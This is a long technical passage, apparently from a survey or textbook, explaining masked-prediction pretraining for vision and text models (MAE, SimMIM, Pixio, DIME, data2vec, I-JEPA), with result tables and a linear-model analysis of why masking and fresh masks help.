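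Several changes in the table shifted linear-probe accuracy by 8 points or more but fine-tuning accuracy by less than one. With a single-layer decoder, for instance, the encoder has to do more of the pixel reconstruction, which makes its last layers less useful for recognising objects. Linear probing keeps those layers frozen, so its accuracy drops, while fine-tuning can retrain them.

To test settings between a linear probe and full fine-tuning, He and colleagues fine-tuned only the last few of the encoder's 24 layers. Retraining just one layer raised accuracy from 73.5% to 81.0%, and retraining four to six came close to full fine-tuning. MoCo v3 did better than MAE in the linear probe but worse when at least one layer was retrained. Both models had the same opportunity to learn from labels, so this is good evidence that MAE's features contain more usable information that a linear probe misses.

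Pretraining helped larger networks most. After a longer run with normalised pixels, MAE's accuracy exceeded that of training from scratch by 1.3 points for the smallest of three networks (83.6% against 82.3%), 3.3 for the middle one and 3.8 for the largest. The largest network reached 86.9%, and 87.8% with larger images, then a record for models trained only on the 1.3 million images of the standard ImageNet dataset. As in the first experiments with denoising autoencoders, pretraining improved results without extra data.

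The representations also transferred to other tasks. On object detection in everyday scenes, the middle-sized network scored 53.3 after pretraining with either MAE or BEiT, and 49.3 after pretraining on ImageNet labels.

### How far away is the nearest visible pixel?

In the same month, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2021) described an even simpler method, *SimMIM*. It keeps the mask tokens in the encoder, replaces the decoder with a single linear layer, and measures the absolute error of the predicted pixels instead of the squared error. Xie and colleagues varied the masking ratio and the size of the hidden squares. The table gives ImageNet accuracy after a short pretraining run and fine-tuning.

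| Side of each hidden square | 40% hidden | 60% hidden | 80% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 81.9 | 82.0 | 82.1 |
| 8 pixels | 82.0 | 82.1 | 82.4 |
| 16 pixels | 82.4 | 82.7 | 82.8 |
| 32 pixels | 82.9 | 82.8 | 82.4 |

Small squares worked best at high ratios, and large squares at lower ones. Squares of 32 pixels still gave 82.7% when only a tenth of the image was hidden. To describe both effects with one number, Xie and colleagues measured the average distance from a hidden pixel to the nearest visible one:

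AvgDist = (1/|M|) Σ_{p in M} min_{q not in M} ‖p − q‖,

where M is now the set of hidden pixels and |M| is their number. For a single hidden square surrounded by visible pixels, this distance is about 2 pixels if the square is 8 pixels wide, 6 if it is 32 wide, and 11 if it is 64 wide. It increases with the masking ratio because neighbouring squares merge into larger gaps.

The most accurate models mostly had an average distance between 10 and 20 pixels. At shorter distances, the network can probably rely on local patterns, and at longer ones the content may be too hard to predict. The differences are small, with nearly all the masks giving between 82% and 83% accuracy. But this explanation also fits MAE's results, where random masks did better than both the regular grid, which has short distances, and the large blocks, which have long ones.

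SimMIM reached 83.8% accuracy after fine-tuning a network with 86 million weights, slightly better than MAE's 83.6%. In the linear probe it scored only 56.7%, compared with 68.0% for MAE, even though Xie and colleagues chose the encoder layer that gave the best result. Larger decoders restored the images slightly better but lowered accuracy after fine-tuning, so a linear layer was enough for an encoder that engineers will fine-tune.

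Both groups found that the loss should cover only the hidden pixels. Including the visible pixels lowered fine-tuned accuracy by about 0.5 points for MAE and 1.1 points for SimMIM (from 82.8% to 81.7%). Xie and colleagues suggested that reconstructing visible pixels wastes some of the model's capacity.

### Pixio: pixel prediction at scale

By 2025, engineers who wanted a ready-made image encoder usually chose a model from the DINO family, whose training targets are features computed by a network. They mostly used MAE as a starting point for fine-tuning. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, tested whether pixel prediction could compete with similar resources. Their model, Pixio, and its main competitor, DINOv3, both come from Meta.

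Yang and colleagues began with a weakness in the original MAE. In a 32-layer encoder, the best features came from around layers 20 to 24 rather than the last layer. To measure this, they classified each ImageNet image by the labels of the ten training images with the most similar representations. Accuracy was 62.1% with features from layer 24 but 55.0% with those from the last layer. In segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class such as "road" or "tree", the score fell from 38.4 at layer 20 to 35.1 at the last layer.

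Yang and colleagues concluded that the decoder is too weak to produce the pixels by itself, so the encoder's last layers do part of its work. This is the same division that the iGPT experiments had suggested within a single network. They made four changes:

- The decoder has 32 layers instead of 8.
- The program hides squares of 4 by 4 patches instead of single patches. An image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 16 such squares, of which 12 are hidden.
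- The encoder has eight class tokens instead of one. A class token is an extra vector that belongs to no patch and can collect information about the whole image.
- The training data are 2 billion images from the web instead of ImageNet's 1.3 million.

Most of the web images showed products or text, so Yang and colleagues filtered them automatically. They first trained a model on the raw collection and recorded its reconstruction loss for each image. They then kept an image if its loss was at least a random number drawn between 0 and 1, so an image with a loss of 0.2 had a 20% chance of being kept. A second filter removed images with little variety of colour, because pages of text can be hard to reconstruct even though they show little of the world.

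The next table shows the effect of the first three changes in a smaller model trained on 13 million ImageNet images, always with 75% of each image hidden. Classification uses the nearest-neighbour test, and the depth test measures the error in estimating the distance to each point in an indoor scene.

| Decoder layers | Hidden squares, in patches | Class tokens | Classification (%) | Depth error (lower is better) | Segmentation |
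|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 × 1 | 1 | 35.3 | 0.431 | 35.8 |
| 32 | 1 × 1 | 1 | 55.8 | 0.410 | 40.4 |
| 32 | 2 × 2 | 1 | 63.3 | 0.358 | 44.5 |
| 32 | 4 × 4 | 1 | 63.5 | 0.387 | 43.5 |
| 32 | 2 × 2 | 4 | 75.1 | 0.360 | 44.8 |

The deeper decoder and the larger squares improved all three results, while extra class tokens helped almost exclusively with classification. A decoder with 32 layers and one and a half times the width reduced classification accuracy from 55.8% to 49.0%, perhaps because a decoder that powerful can do work the encoder should learn to do. Squares of 8 by 8 patches also gave poor results.

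The benefit of large squares seems to conflict with the original MAE experiments, where masking 75% of the image in large blocks hurt performance. But those blocks varied in size and shape, the decoder had only eight layers, and the experiments measured accuracy only on ImageNet. Even in Pixio, the best size depends on the task. Depth estimation works best with squares of 2 by 2 patches, while segmentation often does better with 4 by 4.

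MAE still scored lower than Pixio in segmentation, 37.2 against 46.8, when Yang and colleagues trained both on the larger set of selected web images. Training Pixio on these images instead of the 13 million ImageNet images reduced its depth error from 0.360 to 0.321 but lowered its ImageNet classification accuracy from 75.2% to 59.5%.

The full model's encoder has 5.4 billion weights. In training, it processed about 20 billion images, counting repeats, and saw each distinct image about ten times on average. Its last layer scores 50.2 on segmentation, close to the 50.7 of its best layer. This supports the diagnosis, but the model also differs from MAE in size, masks and data, so the comparison does not isolate the decoder's effect.

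### Pixio against DINOv3

For the main comparison, Yang and colleagues used a Pixio encoder with 631 million weights and a DINOv3 encoder with 841 million. Each learned to reproduce the features of a larger model, which had 5.4 billion weights for Pixio and about 7 billion for DINOv3. The small Pixio model in the table was therefore not trained to predict pixels alone; only the large one was. The MAE model also has 631 million weights and was trained on ImageNet.

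| Test | Better result | MAE | DINOv3 | Pixio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth indoors (NYUv2) | Lower | 0.465 | 0.320 | 0.268 |
| Depth in driving scenes (KITTI) | Lower | 2.740 | 2.386 | 2.210 |
| Depth in driving scenes, without training on them | Lower | 0.090 | 0.081 | 0.083 |
| Depth in an animated film (Sintel), without training on it | Lower | 0.650 | 0.393 | 0.535 |
| Camera pose from two indoor images (ScanNet++) | Higher | 65.6 | 68.5 | 80.5 |
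| Camera pose from two images (ETH3D) | Higher | 20.2 | 26.9 | 37.8 |
| Segmentation of photographs (ADE20K) | Higher | 37.6 | 52.3 | 53.6 |
| Segmentation of satellite images (LoveDA) | Higher | 50.2 | 55.3 | 54.7 |

Pixio's clearest lead is in 3D reconstruction, where a model infers the shape of a scene and the camera positions from two images. The lead is surprising because Pixio trains on single images, while DINOv3 compares several views of the same image. Predicting pixels may force an encoder to retain geometric detail that a model trained on features can discard.

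Pixio and DINOv3 are about equal in segmentation. The table's results come from a fairly complex network on top of the frozen encoder. With a linear layer instead, DINOv3 is ahead by 0.1 on photographs, and Pixio is ahead by 1.2 on satellite images. In a set of robot-control tasks, Pixio averaged 78.4 and DINOv3 averaged 75.3.

DINOv3 did better than Pixio on unfamiliar driving scenes, which Yang and colleagues attributed to the many street scenes in the DINO family's training data. That does not explain why Pixio fell further behind on the animated film. The two models estimated depth roughly correctly for almost the same share of the film's pixels (75.8% for Pixio and 75.6% for DINOv3), so Pixio's higher average error must come from bigger mistakes on the rest.

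Pixio also trailed DINOv3 in a linear probe on ImageNet, but the gap narrowed considerably when Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer of each encoder. DINOv3 had an advantage in this test because ImageNet images were repeated to make up about 10% of its training data. The results show that pixel prediction can produce a competitive encoder, but they don't isolate the effect of the target because the two models also differ in data, size and training procedure.

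### Remaining limits

Yang and colleagues also list changes that did not help Pixio. Varying the masking ratio from image to image did not clearly help, although combining two ratios had helped UltraBERT. Varying the size of the hidden squares was worse than using a single size. Predicting the visible patches as well as the hidden ones made Pixio considerably worse, as in the earlier experiments with MAE and SimMIM.

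A deeper limitation is that the encoder never receives a complete image during pretraining, as it does in use, and a higher masking ratio widens this gap. Yang and colleagues therefore want to move to video, where a model can predict future frames without artificially corrupting the input.

The squared error also gives little weight to subtle features. In *DIME* (2026), Yu, Chen and colleagues pretrained MAE on increasingly large collections of face images, then fine-tuned it to detect the movements of individual facial muscles. Going from 6 million to 20 million images improved its score by only 0.5 points. Their explanation is that learning to predict a feature reduces the loss in proportion to the share of pixel variance that the feature accounts for. If head pose accounts for 30% of the variance in a patch and a slightly raised corner of the mouth for 0.5%, learning to predict the pose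 reduces the loss sixty times as much. A network with limited capacity and training time will favour the pose, however many images it is trained on.

The paper's own method, DIME, reconstructs two partly hidden images of the same person and adds a loss on the difference between the two reconstructions, in which whatever the images have in common cancels out. This loss compares only the direction of the predicted and true differences, not their size, so a small change in expression counts as much as a large change in pose. With the same increase in data, DIME's score rose by 5.9 points.

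DIME needs labels showing which images belong to the same person, so it is not purely self-supervised. The comparison also used a small version of each model. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work on natural images in which the benefit of more data depended mainly on model size and training length, so a larger MAE might have gained more from the additional faces.

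## A solvable model of why hiding the target helps

Squared error gives the most weight to whatever accounts for most of the variance, so in the face images head pose outweighed small facial movements. Plain reconstruction and masked prediction can both use this loss, yet they produce very different features. In *How Mask Matters*, Zhang, Wang and Wang (2022) report that a masked autoencoder reached 61.2% accuracy in a linear probe on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, but only 17.4% without masking. The copying problem explains part of this gap, but an autoencoder with a bottleneck too narrow to copy everything still tends to keep the wrong information.

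### What reconstruction keeps

A linear autoencoder with a bottleneck keeps only the strongest principal components of the data. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) tested how useful these components are for recognising objects. They reduced the images of TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, to the strongest components, which explain 90% of the pixel variance. A classifier trained and tested on the reduced images was right 45% of the time. When they kept only the weakest components, which explain 20% of the variance, accuracy was 55%.

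The comparison is somewhat uneven because a few strong components explain most of the variance in photographs, which leaves many more components in the weak set. But an autoencoder with limited capacity has to select components by variance, and this discards much of what a classifier needs.

Balestriero and LeCun also found that autoencoders learn the strong components first and the weak ones far more slowly, which may be why masked autoencoders benefit from very long training. Reconstruction error is a poor guide to how useful the features are for classification. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they trained some autoencoders only to reconstruct and others with an added classification loss. At the same reconstruction error, classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%.

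For linear networks, adding Gaussian noise to the input provably does not help. With noise of variance σ², keeping a component of variance v lowers the error by v²/(v + σ²). This increases with v, so the highest-variance components remain the best ones to keep at every noise level. The proof does not extend to nonlinear networks, and Gaussian noise improved the early denoising autoencoders on some tasks.

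Masking can change which directions a linear network keeps. Balestriero and LeCun calculated that it brought the features closer to those required for classification on CIFAR-100. On images of Arabic digits, where reconstruction and classification already favoured similar features, masking anything larger than single pixels made the match worse.

### One shared direction and unequal noise

Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, analysed a model simple enough to show exactly what masking changes. Each example has d coordinates, and coordinate i is

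x_i = √(β/d) λ u_i + √γ_i z_i.

The vector u is a direction shared by all examples, λ is the amount of it in a particular example, and β sets the strength of the signal. The noise z_i is independent across coordinates and examples, and its variance γ_i differs between coordinates and averages 1. A useful representation reveals λ, and the later task is to predict whether λ is positive or negative.

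The network has a single hidden unit. Let r be a vector of length 1 and Q a positive scale. For an input x, the unit computes the weighted sum r·x, and the network outputs Q(r·x)r. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the data, the expected error of full reconstruction is

E‖x − Q(r·x)r‖² = tr Σ − (2Q − Q²) rᵀΣr,

where tr Σ is the total variance. The best scale is Q = 1, so training searches for the direction with the largest rᵀΣr. This is the variance along r, and the best r is the first principal component.

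In masked prediction, the program hides each coordinate with probability ρ, and the loss covers only hidden coordinates. Let χ_i be 1 if coordinate i is hidden and 0 if it is visible. The network predicts a hidden x_i as Q r_i times the weighted sum of the visible coordinates. When the squared error is expanded, each pair of coordinates i and j contributes

−2Q E[χ_i(1 − χ_j)] r_i r_j Σ_ij.

For two different coordinates, the average E[χ_i(1 − χ_j)] is ρ(1 − ρ), the probability that i is hidden and j visible. For i = j it is zero, because no coordinate is hidden and visible at once. The sum over all pairs is −2Q times

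ρ(1 − ρ) rᵀ(Σ − diag Σ)r,

where diag Σ contains only the variances. Medina Moreira and colleagues call this quantity the reward for masked prediction, and rᵀΣr the reward for full reconstruction. Under masking, a coordinate's own variance earns nothing, and only its covariance with other coordinates counts. The masked loss also contains a penalty proportional to Q², which grows with the variance of the inputs that the unit relies on and so discourages the use of noisy coordinates.

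### A three-coordinate example

Suppose coordinates 1 and 2 each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8. Coordinate 3 is independent of both and has variance 4.

Under full reconstruction, the reward is 4 if the unit keeps coordinate 3 and 1.8 if it keeps an equal mix of coordinates 1 and 2. The total variance is 6, so the remaining error is 2 in the first case and 4.2 in the second. Training therefore selects coordinate 3, which carries no information about the others.

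For masked prediction, the reward is ρ(1 − ρ) × 1.6 r_1 r_2. It is zero for coordinate 3 alone and largest for the equal mix, where it is 0.8 ρ(1 − ρ). The equal mix is still the best choice when the penalty is included. With the best scale, Q = 1.6, the network predicts a hidden x_1 as 0.8 x_2, which is the best possible linear prediction and reduces the error from 1 to 0.36. The same holds for a hidden x_2. When coordinate 3 is hidden, the best prediction is its mean, and the error is 4 whatever the network has learned.

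The full loss fixes only the product of the two weights, because each of coordinates 1 and 2 can be predicted only from the other. Unequal weights with the optimal product therefore give the same loss as equal ones. But every optimal solution gives coordinate 3 a weight of zero.

### The theorem

With real data, the network has only a finite sample, in which chance correlations can hide the shared direction. Medina Moreira and colleagues studied the limit in which the number of examples n and the number of coordinates d both grow while the ratio n/d stays fixed. They measured success by the cosine between the learned weights and u, which is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for a random direction.

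The theorem assumes a linear network without weight decay, Gaussian λ and u, and a loss averaged over all possible masks. The noise variances must stay above some positive minimum and have a finite mean square. For any β above zero and any masking ratio between 0 and 1, masked prediction then succeeds once the number of examples per coordinate exceeds a finite threshold. Success means that, with probability approaching 1, all the weights that minimise the loss have a cosine with u above a fixed positive value, up to sign.

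Full reconstruction fails on the same data if the noise variances have no upper limit. Its cosine then tends to zero for every fixed number of examples per coordinate, because the noisiest coordinates dominate the first principal component. If the variances have an upper limit γ₊, the proof of failure needs two more conditions:

β E[1/(γ₊ − γ)] < 1 and E[γ²/(γ₊ − γ)²] = ∞.

The first ensures that the shared direction does not stand out above the noisiest coordinates, and the second ensures that enough coordinates have variances close to the limit. Full reconstruction can therefore still work when the noise is unequal. If a fixed fraction of the coordinates have exactly the maximum variance, the signal they share raises the variance of their combination above γ₊, and principal component analysis finds that signal with enough data.

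The guarantee for masking is numerically very weak. For one distribution with variances between 0.25 and 2.5, β = 1 and half the coordinates hidden, the proof requires at least 30,000 examples per coordinate and guarantees a squared cosine of only 1/3072. In simulations with 2,000 coordinates, masked training recovered the direction with just eight examples per coordinate. The theorem also doesn't prove that gradient descent reaches the minimum of the loss, though the simulations did find good solutions.

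Masking gains nothing if all coordinates are equally noisy, because the noise then adds the same amount to rᵀΣr in every direction, and removing the diagonal leaves the ranking of directions essentially unchanged. Both methods begin to recover the direction at α = 1/β², where α = n/d. Above that point, both reach a squared cosine of (αβ² − 1)/(αβ² + β), which is 7/9 for β = 1 and eight examples per coordinate. For masking, these formulas come from the replica method, a technique from statistical physics. They are not rigorously proved here, but they agreed closely with the simulations.

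A simpler remedy for unequal noise is to divide each coordinate by its estimated standard deviation before looking for principal components. In the three-coordinate example, coordinate 3 then has variance 1, while the mix of coordinates 1 and 2 has variance 1.8 and becomes the first principal component. In the simulations by Medina Moreira and colleagues, this method generally recovered the direction better than masked prediction. The theorem explains how masking improves on ordinary reconstruction, but it does not show that masking is the best method for such data.

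### Fresh masks against fixed masks

When a model sees the same example many times, the program can reuse one mask or draw a new one on each pass. The choice matters, even though a mask contains no information about the data, because an example helps the network learn how coordinates i and j are related only if one is hidden and the other visible. This happens with probability 2ρ(1 − ρ) for each random mask. If the mask is fixed, the network never learns from the example's other pairs.

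Medina Moreira and colleagues calculated how many examples the network needs if each has K fixed masks. For a weak signal, recovery begins at

n/d ≈ (κ/β²) × [ 1 + (1/K)( 1/(2ρ(1 − ρ)) − 1 ) ],

where κ is the mean of the squared noise variances. The table gives the factor in square brackets, which is the number of examples needed relative to drawing fresh masks without end.

| Masking ratio | One fixed mask | Ten fixed masks |
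|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.92 | 1.29 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.10 |
| 75% | 2.67 | 1.17 |

Ten masks thus remove nine tenths of the extra examples that a single mask requires. With stronger signals, fresh masks can have a further advantage, because they let the network give more weight to the cleaner coordinates as soon as it begins to find the shared direction. A network with one fixed mask cannot do this at that stage. In one calculation with β = 1.5 and 95% of the coordinates hidden, one fixed mask required 2.28 examples per coordinate for each of three noise distributions, while fresh masks required between 0.44 and 0.55.

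### Tests on images

Standard masked autoencoder training draws fresh masks and also crops and flips the images at random. Even with a fixed mask, a new crop moves different content under the hidden patches, so the network still gets a new prediction task. Medina Moreira and colleagues suspected that this had concealed the benefit of fresh masks, so they removed cropping and flipping from pretraining.

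Medina Moreira and colleagues trained a transformer on ImageNet-100 for 100 passes with 75% of the patches hidden. A linear probe classified 40.0% of images correctly when each image got a new mask on each pass, and 25.3% when each image kept one fixed mask. The correct class was among the probe's top five guesses for 68.8% of images with new masks and 51.2% with fixed masks. Without masks, top-five accuracy was 39.0% even at the best point in the run, after six passes. After that point, the reconstruction error kept falling on both training images and new ones while the probe's accuracy declined, which supports Balestriero and LeCun's argument.

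These figures come from single runs, but averages over three runs also favoured fresh masks. Restoring cropping and flipping narrowed the gap substantially, mainly by improving the results with fixed masks. With a longer schedule and larger batches, fresh masks alone reached 61.5%, about the same as the 61.2% that Zhang and colleagues reported for an ordinary masked autoencoder under different training conditions.

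On CIFAR-10, Medina Moreira and colleagues gave each of 40,000 images between 1 and 32 fixed masks and trained a small convolutional network. Probe accuracy generally rose with the number of masks and approached the accuracy achieved with fresh masks. The networks with few masks overfitted, so the comparison could have depended on when training stopped, but the trend was the same when all the networks had made 125,000 updates at a constant learning rate. Here too, with cropping and flipping, fixed masks worked nearly as well as fresh ones at low masking ratios, but fresh masks remained better at high ratios.

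### Why RoBERTa found so little

An earlier test had suggested that fresh masks hardly matter for text. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) compared them with BERT's original procedure of choosing the masks once, before training. Fresh masks raised the SQuAD score from 78.3 to 78.7 and accuracy on film-review sentiment from 92.5% to 92.9%, but lowered accuracy on MNLI from 84.3% to 84.0%.

The original procedure, however, made ten copies of the data with different masks, so the model saw each mask only four times over 40 passes. According to the simple model's formula, ten masks already provide most of the benefit.

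Medina Moreira and colleagues therefore included a single mask in their own comparison. They trained BERT-Medium, a model with about 51 million weights, on 3.8 million text sequences, showing it each sequence 109 times and hiding 15% of the tokens. The table gives their results after fine-tuning, averaged over three pretraining runs.

| Masks per sequence | MNLI | Sentiment | Average of eight GLUE tasks |
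|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.9 | 87.6 | 62.7 |
| 10 | 76.3 | 88.1 | 65.8 |
| Fresh on every pass | 76.8 | 89.4 | 66.4 |

Going from one mask to ten added 3.1 points to the average, and going from ten to fresh masks added 0.6. This pattern agrees with the theory and explains why RoBERTa's test found little difference. Fresh masks had the best mean score on seven of the eight tasks. The exception was RTE, the small inference test, where all three models did badly and the results varied widely between runs. The effect also depends on repetition, since a text used only once in training can't appear twice with the same mask.

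### Other accounts of what masking teaches

*From Linearity to Non-Linearity* (Bisulco, Balestriero and colleagues, 2025) also solves a linear masked autoencoder, but its model has several hidden units, masks whole patches, and includes visible coordinates in the loss. This loss still rewards capturing the visible coordinates' own variance, so the two analyses describe different optima. Averaged over the masks, the loss becomes an ordinary reconstruction loss plus a penalty on using information from within the same patch. A higher masking ratio or larger patches make the network draw on more distant pixels.

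They illustrated this with a ring of 32 values in which neighbours tend to agree, divided into patches of eight. An ordinary linear autoencoder learned smooth waves across the whole ring. The masked autoencoder gave the most weight to the values at the edges of each patch, which are the most useful for predicting the next patch. This fits the SimMIM experiments, where the distance to the nearest visible pixel helped explain which masks worked.

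Zhang and colleagues linked masked prediction to contrastive learning. If two different visible parts can go with the same hidden part, the network has to produce similar outputs for both, as a contrastive method does for two versions of one image. They proved that if the reconstruction loss is low, a loss measuring how well such pairs match is also low, provided that the decoder, paired with a suitable encoder, could reconstruct its inputs accurately. Two photographs almost never share exactly the same hidden pixels, so for real images the argument has to rely on near matches.

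Matching pairs is easy if all the representations are alike, and Zhang and colleagues found that masked autoencoders' representations occupy only a few dimensions. Based on this analysis, they added a penalty that spreads the representations out, which raised linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 61.2% to 67.5%.

*Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models* (Kong, Ma and colleagues, 2023) assumes that images arise in stages, from abstract variables such as the type of object down to textures and pixels. It proves that a masked autoencoder recovers the variables that the visible and hidden parts share. These are mostly local details if the hidden area is very small, and also if the visible area is very small, because it then reflects too little of the object. In the paper's experiments, hiding 90% of the patches gave representations with properties similar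 to those from hiding 10%. The proof requires every stage to be invertible, which is doubtful for photographs, where one object can completely cover another.

### What the linear model leaves out

The model of Medina Moreira and colleagues has one hidden unit and one useful direction, and the order of its coordinates has no meaning, so it cannot explain the effects of patch size, mask shape or decoder depth. The signal is also visible in the covariance matrix, whereas real networks can use more complicated relations. Bisulco and colleagues acknowledge this limit for linear masked autoencoders, and add that their linear analysis does not cover representations larger than the input, which vision transformers often use. Medina Moreira and colleagues extended their calculations to several nonlinear activation functions, but kept the single hidden unit, and still found that more masks helped.

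The model's most important assumption is that the useless variation is independent across coordinates. In photographs, lighting and background texture affect many patches at once, so a network can predict them in the hidden patches from the visible ones. Suppose the three-coordinate example had a fourth coordinate that was an exact copy of the third. Their covariance would be 4, and the reward for an equal mix of them would be 4ρ(1 − ρ), five times the reward for coordinates 1 and 2. With only one hidden unit, masked prediction would then keep the duplicated noise and lose the correlation between the first two coordinates.

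## I-JEPA and data2vec: predicting hidden features instead of pixels

A network that predicts pixels can lower its loss by learning lighting and other variation that patches share, even if that variation is useless for recognising objects. Learning it brings no benefit if the network instead predicts features that leave it out. But good features normally come from a good encoder, which is what the training is supposed to produce. data2vec and I-JEPA avoid needing a trained encoder in advance by taking the features from a slowly updated copy of the network being trained.

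### data2vec: one procedure for images, speech and text

*data2vec* uses two copies of one transformer. The copy that learns by gradient descent is called the student, and the copy that supplies the targets is called the teacher. With an image, one training step works as follows:

1. The program cuts the image into 196 patches and replaces 60% of them, in blocks, with a learned mask token.
2. The student processes the damaged image and outputs a vector for each hidden patch.
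3. The teacher processes the undamaged image. The program normalises the outputs of the teacher's top six layers and averages them, which gives one target vector per patch.
4. The loss compares the student's vectors with the targets at the hidden patches, and gradient descent adjusts only the student.
5. The program moves the teacher's weights Δ slightly towards the student's weights θ:

Δ ← τΔ + (1 − τ)θ.

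The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's past weights. With τ = 0.9998, each step replaces 0.02% of that average with the student's current weights, so replacing half of it takes about 3,500 steps.

Each target vector depends on the whole image because the teacher uses attention, whereas a patch's pixels depend only on that patch. Target vectors for text also depend on context. BERT has to predict the same token "bank" whether the sentence is about a river or money, but the teacher's vectors for the two uses can differ. In the data2vec experiments, results on speech and images got worse when the teacher could attend to only part of the input.

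After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the 304-million-weight data2vec model reached 86.6% accuracy, compared with 85.9% for the masked autoencoder (MAE). In speech recognition with ten minutes of labelled audio, the smaller data2vec model got 12.3% of words wrong, compared with 15.6% for a comparable model that predicts learned discrete units of sound. This advantage disappeared for large models with 960 hours of labelled speech. On text, data2vec scored 82.7 on GLUE, compared with 82.5 for a retrained RoBERTa. Text may benefit least because words already omit most of the irrelevant detail that pixels and sound waves contain.

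### I-JEPA: context, targets and predictor

In 2022, Yann LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in which a network predicts the representation of one part of an input from the representation of another. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (Assran, Duval and colleagues, 2023) introduced I-JEPA, which applies the idea to images.

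I-JEPA picks four target blocks, each covering 15% to 20% of the image, or about 29 to 39 of its 196 patches. It then picks a context block that covers at least 85% of the image and removes every patch that also belongs to a target block. On average, about a quarter of the image's patches remain as context.

The context encoder processes only these patches. A narrower transformer, the predictor, receives the encoder's output and one mask token for each patch of a target block, with that patch's position. It outputs a vector for each of these patches and runs once per block. Meanwhile, the teacher processes the complete image, and the program selects its output vectors at the target positions. The loss is

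L = (1/4) Σ_blocks Σ_{j in block} ‖ŝ_j − s_j‖²,

where ŝ_j is the predicted vector for patch j and s_j is the teacher's. Gradient descent trains the context encoder and the predictor, and the teacher follows the context encoder by the same kind of moving average as in *data2vec*. The layout resembles MAE's, with the predictor in place of the decoder.

In a linear probe on ImageNet, the I-JEPA encoder with 86 million weights reached 72.9% accuracy after 600 passes over the data, and MAE reached 68.0% after 1,600. With 304 million weights, I-JEPA reached 77.5% and MAE reached 76.0%. Computing the targets makes each I-JEPA step about 7% slower, but I-JEPA needs roughly a fifth as many steps as MAE. MAE counted objects in artificial scenes more accurately, with 90.5% against 86.7% for the largest models.

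Assran, Duval and colleagues also trained I-JEPA to predict pixels. With labels for 1% of ImageNet, the linear probe's accuracy fell from 66.9% to 40.7%, even though the pixel version trained for longer. That gap probably exaggerates the effect of the target, because the pixel version used I-JEPA's masks and settings. With its own recipe, MAE, which also predicts pixels, reached 67.1% with the same share of labels and a network of the same size, although that figure is the better of its linear-probing and fine-tuning results. The masks also had a large effect when the target was features. In a smaller model, accuracy was 54.2% with I-JEPA's blocks and 17.6% with scattered patches.

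### Why the features don't become constant

Let E be the encoder and P the predictor. Training both networks to predict features by minimising the average of ‖P(E(x̃)) − E(x)‖² allows a trivial solution, known as collapse, in which E outputs the same vector for every input, P reproduces it, and the loss is zero.

A small example shows how the teacher helps. Take a visible number a and a hidden number b, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and with a correlation of 0.8. The encoder multiplies its input by w, and the predictor multiplies the result by p. If one encoder computes both sides, the expected loss is

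E[(pwa − wb)²] = w²(p² − 1.6p + 1).

The bracket is at least 0.36 for every p, so shrinking w always lowers the loss, and gradient descent drives w towards zero. If a teacher with weight v instead computes the target vb, and v is held fixed during the step, the derivative of the loss with respect to w is 2p²w − 1.6pv. When the teacher matches the student, v equals w, and the derivative becomes 2pw(p − 0.8). This is zero for the best predictor, p = 0.8, so the gradient doesn't push w towards zero, even though shrinking w and v together would still lower the loss.

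The argument depends on the predictor staying close to optimal. If the predictor is optimal, the encoder can improve only by keeping more information about the target. Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, hypothesize that the moving average keeps the predictor close to optimal by making the targets change slowly. A constant output still has zero loss, so the objective alone does not rule it out.

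Collapse happens in practice. The *data2vec* paper reports that it was most likely when the learning rate was too high, the teacher followed the student too quickly, or neighbouring targets were very similar, as in speech. For speech, *data2vec* normalises the targets across each recording to keep them varied. *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports three collapsed runs, in which probes classified 6.5% to 10.1% of examples correctly.

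LeJEPA, a method by Balestriero and LeCun, does not use the moving average. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) describes it as pushing the representations towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction. A constant output has no spread, so this penalty excludes it directly.

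DINOv2 and DINOv3 combine masked feature prediction with another objective. Their main loss trains a student to match a moving-average teacher on different crops of the same image. A second loss, taken from the earlier method iBOT, trains the student to predict the teacher's outputs for patches hidden from the student. In DINOv2, these outputs are assignments to learned clusters, so the loss is a cross-entropy. *Pretext Matters* (Ivezić, Pleasure and colleagues, 2026) explains that the masked loss was added to strengthen fine local features.

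### Eight mask shapes

Xie and Alanwar used 151 training runs on images and video to investigate why I-JEPA is so sensitive to the mask. In the main comparison, they trained a small vision transformer on ImageNet-100 with each of eight mask shapes. The model always predicted 92 of the 196 patches from 76 visible ones, and the other 28 were neither input nor target. They repeated the comparison with normalised pixels as the target. The table gives linear-probe accuracy in per cent. The inpainting column shows, in decibels, how well a simple algorithm based only on the assumption that images are mostly smooth restores areas of each shape. Higher values mean a closer match to the original.

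| Shape of the hidden area | Inpainting (dB) | Feature target | Pixel target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strips one patch tall | 17.0 | 40.3 | 52.9 |
| Evenly dispersed patches | 17.7 | 42.0 | 53.1 |
| Randomly scattered patches | 17.2 | 40.8 | 55.1 |
| 12 blocks | 15.7 | 49.1 | 59.2 |
| 4 blocks | 13.8 | 64.3 | 59.8 |
| 2 blocks | 13.8 | 65.3 | 59.1 |
| Quarters of the image | 13.1 | 57.0 | 55.5 |
| 1 block | 13.4 | 62.9 | 58.3 |

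Accuracy varied by 25 points across the mask shapes with feature targets and by 7 points with pixel targets. Pixel targets did better with strips, scattered patches and small blocks, and feature targets did better with large blocks. An experiment that compares the two targets under a single mask shape can therefore favour either one, depending on the shape.

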